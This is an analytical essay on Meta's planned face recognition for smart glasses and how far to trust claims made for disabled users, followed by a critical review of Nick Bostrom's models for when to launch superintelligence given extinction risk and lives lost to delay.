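In February 2026 the New York Times reported on internal Meta documents about NameTag, a feature that would let people wearing the company's camera glasses identify someone in front of them and hear about that person from an AI assistant. Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026) summarises the report. Meta had planned to introduce NameTag at a conference for blind people before releasing it to everyone. A memo said the launch would come when many likely critics "would have their resources focused on other concerns". The conference launch never happened, according to Wareable's *Meta internally testing 'Name Tag' facial recognition for smart glasses*.

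Digital Trends' *Meta is building face recognition into your glasses* says engineers were considering two versions. One would recognise only people the wearer was already connected to on Meta's platforms. The other would recognise anyone with a public Facebook or Instagram account, which would make it much like the app for naming strangers discussed above.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a campaign group, wrote to federal and state regulators on the day of the report to warn that wearers could identify people at protests, clinics and support groups. At the end of March, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) and 63 other signatories told Meta that the feature would help stalkers and blackmailers. One signatory was a network of autistic people, but no organisation of blind people signed. Engadget's *Meta warned by dozens of organizations* reports that in April a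 coalition of more than 70 groups wanted Meta to abandon the feature, because they thought no design change or opt-out could make it safe.

On June 4 WIRED revealed that Meta had been adding parts of NameTag to its phone app since January, although the feature was switched off. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times. According to WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses*, the app would have turned each face the glasses captured into a faceprint, compared it with those stored on the wearer's phone, and alerted the wearer to any match. If there was no match, it would have cropped the picture of the face and saved it in a folder marked "pending".

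Meta removed the code a day later (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*). Its head of communications had said the company couldn't answer questions about the feature because the feature did not exist. Meta also would not tell WIRED whether it was building the tool for blind people.

In July Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, confirmed that the company was considering face recognition after all. According to Social Media Today, he said that the feature blind people request most from Meta is being told who is in the room. He described a version that would recognise only people the wearer had met and chosen to save, with the data encrypted on the wearer's device. He added that he would use it himself at parties, so Meta evidently has a much larger market in mind than blind people.

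### What blind people want from it

Bosworth's claim about blind users is plausible. A blind person who walks into a meeting may not know who is there until the others speak. Some people already use face recognition to find out. Kevin Chao described using it on EchoVision, glasses made for blind users, on Double Tap, a podcast about technology for blind people (*Agiga EchoVision Experiences, Sunglasses & “Confiscated Eyes”*). Meta's glasses have admirers too, even without face recognition. After a journalist doubted the point of the glasses' live AI assistant, Jason Valley, who is visually impaired, contacted the journalist to explain how the technology had made him more independent (Song (2025), *How the low-vision community embraced AI smart glasses*).

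Ariana Aboulafia, who leads work on disability at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation in Washington, accepts that some blind people find Meta's smart glasses useful. But Aboulafia (2026), in *For Meta’s Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought*, accuses the company of using accessibility as a "Trojan horse" for a tool that threatens everyone's privacy. She points out that this includes disabled people, who are more likely than others to suffer stalking and violence from a partner, and that a blind passer-by can't see the small light that shows the glasses are recording.

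Steve Kelley, writing for the American Foundation for the Blind, says that Meta designed its glasses for social media users and that they help blind people "purely by chance". His point is a fair reply to a company that presents the glasses as an accessibility aid, but it is no reason for a blind person to do without them. Kelley adds that they cost less than glasses designed for blind people because Meta made them for a mass market.

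These views conflict less than they seem to. Bosworth says blind people want to recognise people they know, and Jonathan Mosen, who complained when Be My AI stopped describing faces, did not ask for strangers' names either. Aboulafia mainly objects to identifying people from their Meta accounts. Most of the disagreement is over whether Meta would stop at recognising people the user knows.

### How much an interested speaker's word is worth

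Whether NameTag would help blind people doesn't depend on Meta's motives. A company can plan a launch cynically and still have a useful product, just as a ramp that a shop installs for deliveries also lets in wheelchair users.

Motives affect how far to trust a claim that outsiders can't check, such as Bosworth's about what blind users ask for most. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that most blind people want a certain feature. A researcher with nothing to gain would have a 90% chance of reporting this if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false, so such a report should raise your estimate to 90%. A company that hopes to sell the feature might have a 95% chance of saying the same thing if it is true and a 75% chance if it is false. The company may well be right, but its claim should raise your estimate only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.75), or about 56%.

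Bosworth also said that blind people were not asking for a central database of faces. This part of his account is easier to believe because Meta would probably gain more from a feature that recognised everyone.

If a speaker gives an argument instead of just their word, other people can check its steps. SB 915, a 2024 California bill that did not become law, would have given cities power over driverless cars on their streets. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, named it the worst bill of the year for vulnerable communities, citing the National Federation of the Blind's view that blind people would be among those who gain most from the cars. Waymo, Google and Uber were among the group's first funders, though Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021) reports that funders do not vote on its policies.

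Chamber of Progress argued that a ban in one city could block a journey between two others. A map shows that this is true, regardless of who funds the group. Its employment argument is weaker. It said that more than 70% of working-age blind adults do not work full-time and that driverless cars would give them a way to get to work. But this figure doesn't show how many of them lack full-time work because of transport. Driverless cars won't help applicants who are rejected because an online test doesn't work with their screen readers.

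In September 2024, NaNoWriMo, a charity that challenged people to write a novel in a month, said that condemning AI outright had "classist and ableist undertones" (ableism is prejudice against disabled people). It argued that some writers' brains need outside help to reach certain goals. One of its sponsors, ProWritingAid, sold writing software with AI features.

Many disabled writers were angry. Laura Elliott, for example, replied that disabled writers don't need AI to be creative, and that it was ableist to suggest they do. Others objected that companies had trained the models on authors' work without permission, an objection that applies no matter who uses the tools. NaNoWriMo later revised its statement.

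It had a reasonable point about blanket condemnation, since a rule against all AI would also forbid dictation software and spelling help that some disabled writers rely on. But calling the critics prejudiced did not answer their objections. Rejecting NameTag because of Meta's memo is the same mistake, since both rely on the speaker's supposed motives instead of evidence about the product.

### Whether funding changes what groups say

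Technology companies also pay organisations of disabled people directly. The National Federation of the Blind's *2026 National Convention Agenda* (2026) lists Waymo, Google and Microsoft among its top sponsors, with Meta one level down and Uber and Lyft below that. Zoox, Tesla and Be My Eyes gave smaller sponsorships.

The federation still criticized companies that gave it money. One convention session taught blind people how to take Uber and Lyft to small claims court for refusing rides. The National Federation of the Blind (2026) also passed a resolution demanding that Meta stop introducing faults that make Facebook hard to use with a screen reader, and another expressing disappointment with Microsoft over its new email program. Meta presented its glasses at the convention that evening.

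These resolutions are only partly reassuring. They ask sponsors to make their products work for blind people, which would also bring the sponsors more customers. Opposing the release of a sponsor's product for the sake of other people would be a harder test for the federation. None of its 16 resolutions in 2026 was about face recognition or driverless cars.

The evidence on patient groups is better. In 2017 Matthew McCoy and colleagues reported that at least 83% of 104 large American patient organisations took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. The same year, Susannah Rose and colleagues published a survey in which about 8% of patient groups said they had felt pressure to adjust their positions to suit corporate donors. The true share could be higher, because groups may not notice such pressure or may not want to admit it.

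Dora Lin and colleagues compared what organisations said about a federal guideline meant to reduce opioid prescribing. Most of the organisations supported it, but those funded by opioid makers were more likely to oppose it. This doesn't prove that the money changed anyone's mind, because a company may fund groups that already agree with it.

Marianne Bertrand and colleagues dealt with part of this problem in 2021 by looking at the timing of corporate donations to American charities. Shortly after a company's foundation gave money to a charity, the charity became more likely to comment on the same proposed regulations as the company, and its comments became more similar to the company's. The money might have helped charities that already agreed with the company to comment, rather than changing their views. Even then, a regulator who hears from both may mistake their comments for independent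 agreement, although the company has funded the charity.

Regulators could require every group that comments on a product to disclose any money it receives from the product's maker or the maker's rivals. Excluding groups that take such money would leave many disabled people with nobody to represent them. Regulators could also ask how each group knows what its members want. A survey of members would be much stronger evidence than a statement by the group's president.

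### What disabled people say when researchers ask

Between July and October 2025, the American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 American adults who used AI at least occasionally. Of these, 1,070 had a disability or health condition, including 368 who were blind or had low vision. People could answer online, by telephone or in American Sign Language, and more than 15 disability organisations helped develop the questions. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

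The sample is large, but it leaves out everyone who avoids AI or can't use it. About 84% of participants had jobs and 72% had at least a bachelor's degree, so they were much better off than most disabled Americans. The results are more useful for comparing the disabled and nondisabled people in the survey than for estimating what disabled people in general think.

Participants did report benefits. Among disabled people, 44% had used AI to describe images, compared with 26% of nondisabled people, and about a third of disabled people who used AI at work used it for this. Almost three-quarters of blind participants thought the development of driverless cars was important, compared with half of all disabled participants. Chamber of Progress was therefore right that many blind people care about the cars, but it also called them affordable. Only 36% of the 165 people who had ridden in one said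 they could pay for a ride whenever they wanted, and another 18% said they couldn't afford to ride again.

The survey gives less support to NaNoWriMo's position. Disabled people were slightly less likely than others to use AI for writing or taking notes (58% compared with 64%). But blind people who did use it were more likely than sighted users to call it extremely helpful, so a ban on such tools might still harm blind users more.

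Some figures rest on very few people. The foundation's finding that 49% of blind riders considered driverless cars fully accessible comes from only 35 people. Among people who took an automated test or interview for a job, 15% of disabled people (21 people) had trouble with it beyond lack of time or having to change their computer's settings, compared with 5% of nondisabled people (three people).

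Disabled people were also more than twice as likely to have had an insurer or doctor refuse them treatment or a drug in the past two years (28% compared with 11%). Almost half of those refused suspected AI was involved. They may be right, but patients usually can't see how an insurer reached its decision, and people who need more care have more chances to be refused it.

Mistakes in image descriptions harmed 91 disabled people or made their lives harder, about one in five of those who used the descriptions. One person asked an AI for the directions on a tube of ointment and was told to chew four tablets twice a day. Yet disabled users rated the descriptions as more accurate than nondisabled users did, and rated captions as less accurate. Silverman and colleagues suggest that disabled people notice mistakes more easily in captions than in descriptions. If so, when users can't check what a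 product tells them, asking them how much it helps will overstate the benefit.

Researchers asked people who used image descriptions whether they would prefer an AI tool or a human to read them something sensitive. Among blind users, 60% preferred the AI if it did not save or share the pictures, but only 16% did if it shared them with a technology company. The question was about reading sensitive information rather than recognising faces, but the answers suggest that many blind people would want NameTag, Meta's face recognition feature, only if Meta never received the pictures.

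For an earlier study, published in 2025, the foundation asked 32 experts on AI and disability for their predictions. They strongly agreed that automated hiring systems could unintentionally screen out disabled applicants, and that AI decisions about health insurance could do the most harm to people with unusual needs. Unsurprisingly, given how differently driverless cars affect blind people and wheelchair users, they disagreed deeply about whether the cars would do disabled people more good than harm.

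The Center for Democracy and Technology and the American Association of People with Disabilities also published a report in 2025, *Building a Disability-Inclusive AI Ecosystem*, which recommends including disabled people when organisations design, buy and check AI systems. The report analyses good practice, so it is better evidence of how to consult disabled people than of what they would say.

Silverman and colleagues did not ask anyone how long they would wait for a safer product. Researchers could find out by offering choices like those heart failure patients made between imaginary devices. A blind participant might choose between glasses available today that recognise friends whose faces the wearer has saved, and glasses that also name strangers but arrive a year later and put some people in danger. The answers would show how much the ability to name strangers is worth to the people a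 company says it wants to release it for.

### Questions for anyone who speaks for beneficiaries

When a company says that disabled people need its product, it helps to know who asked for it. Claire Stanley asked D.C. officials herself to allow driverless cars, which is better evidence than a company's account of what its customers requested. Likewise, critics such as privacy groups that say disabled people oppose a feature should be able to say which disabled people they asked.

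The next question is whether those people could use the product on the day of its release. Wheelchair users, for example, lose nothing from a delay in driverless cars that they can't board. Blind people could probably use NameTag, since Meta's *AI glasses empower people who are blind or low-vision* already advertises hands-free descriptions. But because the federation has complained about Facebook, Meta should let blind testers try the whole process of saving and removing a face before it makes any promises.

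A narrower release might give blind people most of the benefit. Aboulafia cites sales of seven million pairs of Meta's glasses in 2025. If one wearer in a hundred is blind, releasing NameTag only to blind people would put it on 70,000 pairs instead of seven million. But Meta would have to ask for proof of blindness. A version for everyone that recognised only saved friends would avoid this, and blind people could still buy the glasses at a mass-market price.

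Even that version would have to scan strangers' faces, because the glasses can't tell whether someone is a friend without checking. But they could delete the result at once instead of saving it in a folder, as Meta's unreleased code would have done. The coalition of more than 70 groups rejects this version too. Its best reason is that Meta could widen the feature later, since WIRED found that the list of faces on the phone was set up to receive updates from the company. A design that could only store faces the wearer had saved, with outside researchers checking every update, would answer much of this objection.

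Who would bear the risk also matters. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan*, a 2025 submission to the US government, says algorithms that put any group at risk should not be deployed. The submission welcomes AI that gives disabled people more control over their lives, but taken literally, its rule would exclude image descriptions, because they can mislead blind people about their medicines. A blind person can decide for herself whether to accept that risk, but she can't decide for the strangers NameTag could put at risk.

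The people at risk may also be disabled. In another of its 2026 resolutions, the National Federation of the Blind complained that delivery robots move so quietly along pavements that blind pedestrians may not notice them, and asked for robots that make a sound. The robots' makers could truthfully say that home deliveries help disabled customers, but they would also need to consult the blind people who have to walk past the robots.

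## The argument for delaying superintelligence, and for not delaying it

The largest benefit anyone has claimed for AI is a much longer life for everyone now alive. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, might cure diseases and even reverse ageing. Many researchers think it could also kill everyone. Developers could use a delay to make it safer, but many old or seriously ill people would die before it arrived.

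*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects estimates of the danger. Yoshua Bengio, the most cited living scientist, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going very badly wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, regard disaster as almost certain and want a worldwide ban on advanced AI.

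### Bostrom's surgery analogy

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) replies that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone will still die, only later. About 170,000 people die every day. Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. Bostrom compares it to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, she will probably die within months. The operation might kill her, but if it succeeds, she gets many more years in better health. She might do well to wait for a more skilful surgeon, as long as her heart lasts that long.

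The analogy depends on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts short about eight billion lives. Bostrom treats the view as one perspective among several and leaves the interests of future people to later work. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" matters, such as the moral status of digital minds, and says his results do not by themselves support any policy.

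### Launching now or never

Suppose that without superintelligence everyone has the same yearly chance of dying, m0. Their average remaining life is 1/m0 years, so a rate of 2.5% gives 40 years. If superintelligence arrives safely, the rate falls to m1 and average remaining life rises to 1/m1 years. Quality of life is q0 before superintelligence and q1 after.

Launching now carries a probability x that everyone dies at once, and a probability 1 − x that everyone gets the longer life. It is better than never launching if

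(1 − x) × q1/m1 > q0/m0

which rearranges to

x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

Bostrom gets his 40 years by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1,400 years. He also tries a gain of only 20 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction at which launching is still better.

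| Life expectancy after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Even the lowest of these figures is above Bengio's 20% and Amodei's 25%, which also cover catastrophes that would leave some people alive. But hardly anyone proposes never building superintelligence, so the choice that matters is when to launch it. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want it eventually, after a very long delay.

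### How long to wait

To find the best date, Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed fraction every year. Waiting another year makes the launch safer, but some people die before they can benefit. In the simplest version of the model, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

where r is the rate of safety progress (strictly, −ln(1 − g) if the risk falls by a fraction g each year). If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the best moment comes when the risk reaches 18.6%. Starting from 20%, that takes eight months. Starting from 50%, it takes 9.4 years.

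The best wait before launch is longest when the risk falls at a moderate rate. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, waiting reduces it so little that it is best to launch at once. If it falls by 90% a year, the best wait is 1.7 years, because researchers soon remove most of the risk.

Bostrom then adds three complications. First, people may care less about benefits in the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, while one of 40 years is worth 18. If the choice is between launching now and never, discounting alone lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 44%. Second, life after a successful launch may be better as well as longer, which favours an earlier date. Finally, few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, so Bostrom values each extra year somewhat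 less than the last.

The table shows how long it is best to wait if the risk falls by 10% a year. Each column keeps the assumptions of the columns to its left.

| Risk at the start | Life-years only | With 3% discounting | With life twice as good | With risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
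| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

With all three complications and a starting risk of 50%, waiting until the best launch date still leaves a risk of about 21%.

The waits are also probably too short, because the model exaggerates how many people will die in the next few years. It gives everyone, including children, the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean more than 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. Putting 0.75% into the formula lowers the risk at which it is best to launch from 18.6% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the wait grows from eight months to about ten years, allowing for a slow rise in the death rate as the people alive now get older. The correction matters less when the model includes discounting and a better life after launch,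 but it still turns an immediate launch into a wait of nearly two and a half years.

### Fast development and a late pause

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Until developers have built a superintelligent system, researchers can only study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once one exists, they can test it directly and perhaps use it to help with the research. In a more detailed version of the model, Bostrom assumes that the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next twelve months. After that, the rate drops to 5–10% and eventually to 2%.

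Suppose the technology would normally be ready in five years, safety research lowers the risk by 10% a year until then, and an immediate launch would carry a 20% risk. The best plan, if developers could manage it, would be to finish the system straight away and then pause for 16 months, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause would remove almost half of the risk, and extending it would achieve much less.

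The plan relies on invented rates of progress and on developers actually stopping. Bostrom says the leading company is probably only a few months ahead of its rivals. If it hurried and then paused for three months before a rival caught up, the risk at launch would be about 15%. If it took the full five years and then paused for four months, the risk would be about 8%. A company that isn't sure it can pause later therefore has a good reason not to hurry now.

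The pause also doesn't need a fixed length. In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and developers test it repeatedly as they improve it. In one scenario, tests lengthen the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, good results allow an earlier launch, and the average risk rises slightly. In both scenarios people do better on average, as long as the decision-maker is willing to act on a bad result. OpenAI did so on a much smaller scale when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

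### Why the old, the sick and the poor might want it sooner

The best launch date for the average person is not the best date for everyone. Someone with ALS who expects to live three more years has a yearly death rate of about 33%. By the simple formula, with the risk falling by 10% a year, launching would be in her interest at any risk below 76%. For someone who expects to live sixty more years, the threshold is 13%. If the risk starts at 50%, the patient should want a launch today, while the healthier person should want to wait nearly thirteen years, by which time the patient would almost certainly be dead.

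People in pain or poverty also have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Bostrom points out that although the populations of poor countries are younger, their life expectancy is so much lower that they have fewer years left on average in which to wait.

Giving priority to the worse off therefore seems to favour an earlier launch, and the effect could be large. If the 0.75% of people who will die within a year count double, the level of risk at which it is best to launch rises from 6% to about 12%.

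However, a failed launch would also create people who are very badly off. Imagine a ten-year-old who would otherwise live to 80 and an 85-year-old who would otherwise live to 90, each of whom would get another 1,400 years if the launch succeeded. If we add up their years, launching is better than never launching as long as the risk of failure is below 97%. If we instead add up the square roots of their lifespans, as one kind of prioritarian would, the limit falls to about 90%, because dying at ten is by far the worst outcome for either of them. Giving priority to whoever ends up worst off therefore favours caution, even though giving priority to people who are badly off now favours speed.

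### Four ways of counting age

Whether the 85-year-old counts as worse off than the child depends on how age enters the comparison. Bostrom considers four possibilities.

| What makes someone better off | Whose interests get extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years left to live | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Later |
| A longer life in total | People whose whole lives will be shortest | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
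| A life of about 70 years, with little value in more | People who might not reach 70 | Much later |

Bostrom rejects counting only the years someone has already lived. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic disease and will both die at 30, but a single available dose of a treatment would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the child has the stronger claim merely for having lived less long. If total length of life is what matters, their claims are equal.

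Counting total length of life also tends to favour the old in rich countries, because children there can expect decades of medical progress. Bostrom estimates that people now aged about 80 will have the shortest lives overall. In poor countries the pattern is harder to work out, because so many babies die.

He calls the last possibility the "full cup" view, since it treats a person as a cup that about seventy years of life can fill. On this view, a launch should be delayed considerably, because the old would gain little from more years, while the young would risk losing a full life that most of them could otherwise expect. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable after seventy mainly because old people are often ill, lonely and in pain, and superintelligence might change that. Even now, many old people value life highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than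 two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year in exchange for excellent health.

This is a good reason to think that an 85-year-old would benefit from more years, but it does not show that her claim to them is as strong as a child's claim to reach 70. Someone can accept that both would gain equally and still think the child should come first, because the older woman has already lived to 70 and the child might not.

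### Killing 97% so that 3% can live for 1,400 years

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. One reader pointed to a footnote that lets x stand for the expected share of humanity that dies instead of the chance that everyone dies. The launch condition would then be met by killing 97% of people for certain if the other 3% got to live for 1,400 years, because the average time people have left to live would rise from 40 years to 42. Most people would find this horrifying, but the reader argued that Bostrom's gamble, a 97% chance that everyone dies, is even worse for anyone who cares about future generations, since the surviving 3% could at least have descendants.

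Bostrom answered that the simple formula shows only when average life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that it ignores how unequally the years are distributed. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance. The reader replied that the later models have the same problem. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching at the best time still carries a 32% risk, which is equivalent on average to killing about a third of humanity.

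The reader is right that the objection also applies to the more complicated models. Bostrom's allowance for risk aversion, applied to lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years, lowers the share of people it would be worth killing only from 97% to 93%. Counting harm done for more than help withheld doesn't lower it much either. If the years destroyed by a failed launch counted ten times as much as the years gained from a successful one, the share would still be 77%. To reject the bargain, one has to deny, as people who compare individual complaints do, that enormous gains to some people can make up for the deaths of others.

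### People who do not exist yet

In an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered the same choice but counted everyone who might ever live. If humanity spread to other stars, it could support vast numbers of people, so every second of delay would prevent trillions of possible lives. Extinction would prevent far more, because galaxies last for billions of years. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so by this reasoning, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

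The two papers contradict each other less than this suggests, because they differ mainly in the question they address. The 2003 paper ends by considering what would follow if only people who already exist, or who will exist anyway, mattered. It concludes that speed would then deserve more emphasis, because people alive now can benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives before they die. The 2026 paper works out that idea in detail.

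The best launch date is very sensitive to even a little concern for future generations. The LessWrong reader who raised the 97% objection also reran the simplest model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to eleven years. People could still expect about 1,000 years of life, and the risk at launch fell to about 6%. In every case the reader tried, the launch came at least four years later than it had without the sacrifice.

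Most people probably care that much about whether humanity continues. A critic who posts as habryka suggested asking any politician how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. He thought almost all of them would call it a catastrophe, although a person-affecting view gives little reason to. Others on the forum doubted that people care so strongly. They pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which most people, when asked directly, did not consider extinction uniquely bad. But in the same research, many more people considered it uniquely bad when the question drew their attention to the long-term future.

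Bostrom said in the discussion that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct. He thinks, reasonably, that it may deserve some votes in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories share the decision. But if theories that count future people get even a modest share of the votes, the parliament would probably choose a much later date than the paper's tables suggest.

### Whether anyone has agreed to the operation

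Launching superintelligence would risk everyone's life, including the lives of people who had refused, whereas a patient decides whether to have an operation and only she can die from it. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000.

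Häggström offers no survey to support this doubt, but it is fair. An ALS patient has a strong interest in an early launch but may not want one, perhaps because she cares more about her children's safety than about her own survival. In the heart failure survey described earlier, serious illness did not make patients much more willing to accept an unproven device, even though only they would have borne the risk.

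Bostrom replies that old people may accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and young people an earlier one for their parents' sake, so the two effects might roughly cancel out. That seems too simple, because losing a young child is different from losing an elderly parent, whose death is expected.

Jan Kulveit, another critic on the forum, also complained that the paper leaves out most of what people want, including that the world not end. Bostrom answered that working out the consequences for one set of interests can help whoever decides. He is right, but the analysis can't replace asking people.

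Häggström also worries about how powerful people will use the paper. He fears that readers will remember its comparison of launching superintelligence to surgery for a fatal disease, even though Bostrom can say he only calculated what one view implies. Kulveit predicted the same thing, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

### Whether the cures would arrive, and for whom

The argument for launching can hold even if a safe superintelligence probably wouldn't extend anyone's life. Bostrom says he chose the 1,400-year lifespan somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration. Suppose a safe superintelligence has only a one in ten chance of making such long lives possible, and people otherwise live as long as they do now. The expected lifespan after a safe launch is then 176 years, and launching is still better than never launching at any risk below 77%.

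The case for launching is more sensitive to doubt about who would receive the medicine. One LessWrong reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years. The average life would then lengthen by about four hours, and launching would be worthwhile only if the risk of extinction were below about 1 in 80,000. This is an extreme case, and costly treatments usually become cheaper. But disabled people on low incomes already struggle to afford driverless taxis, so the poor can't assume they would be among the first to benefit. Bostrom's paper sets aside most questions about who would benefit.

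A launch could also be worse than extinction. Several readers feared that whoever controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The launch condition cannot represent this because it assumes that q1 is positive and that a launch either succeeds or kills people. Anyone who thinks such an outcome is likely should accept much less risk than the condition allows.

### Cures from less dangerous AI

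Patients might not need superintelligence to be cured. More limited AI systems could help scientists develop drugs without being able to take over the world, and several readers objected that the paper gives this possibility too little weight. These systems would be like a substitute treatment that patients can use while a drug is delayed. If better medicine doubled the average remaining life from 40 years to 80, the optimal risk at launch in the simple model would fall from 18.6% to 10%. If the risk started at 20%, the optimal wait would be 6.6 years instead of eight months.

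Bostrom accepts this logic, writing that if people could be confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years for superintelligence, since most people would still be alive then. But he expects progress against ageing to be slow without superintelligence, and new treatments need long trials before they reach most of the world. On the forum he added that AI might speed up this research before it becomes superintelligent, which is another reason to start any pause as late as possible.

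One reader complained that Bostrom models safety progress in detail but never estimates how likely such medical breakthroughs are, even though Bostrom admits they could postpone the best date considerably. This is a serious gap. It also suggests that governments could help the sick, on almost any view, by speeding up medical uses of AI that pose little danger to other people, whatever they decide about superintelligence.

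### What could go wrong with a pause

Even if a pause would be worthwhile in theory, governments might carry it out badly, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. A pause might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Development might move to military programmes or to less careful countries. Computer hardware might keep improving, so that AI advanced dangerously fast once the pause ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent, because healthy people in middle age, who usually hold power, would always have a reason to wait a little longer.

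A reader who supports a pause replied that most of these costs would arise only if the pause failed. That is true, but a government has to choose between policies it can carry out. Fast development followed by a late pause should be judged the same way, since it could fail just as easily if the leading company refused to stop.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause and use up its lead on safety work, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. National and international bans could last longer, but they are more likely to become permanent or require oppressive enforcement. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

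A one-year suspension of this kind could lead to up to 62 million deaths, if a launch at the start of the year would have saved everyone who died during it. Since a failed launch would kill about eight billion people, the suspension would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point.
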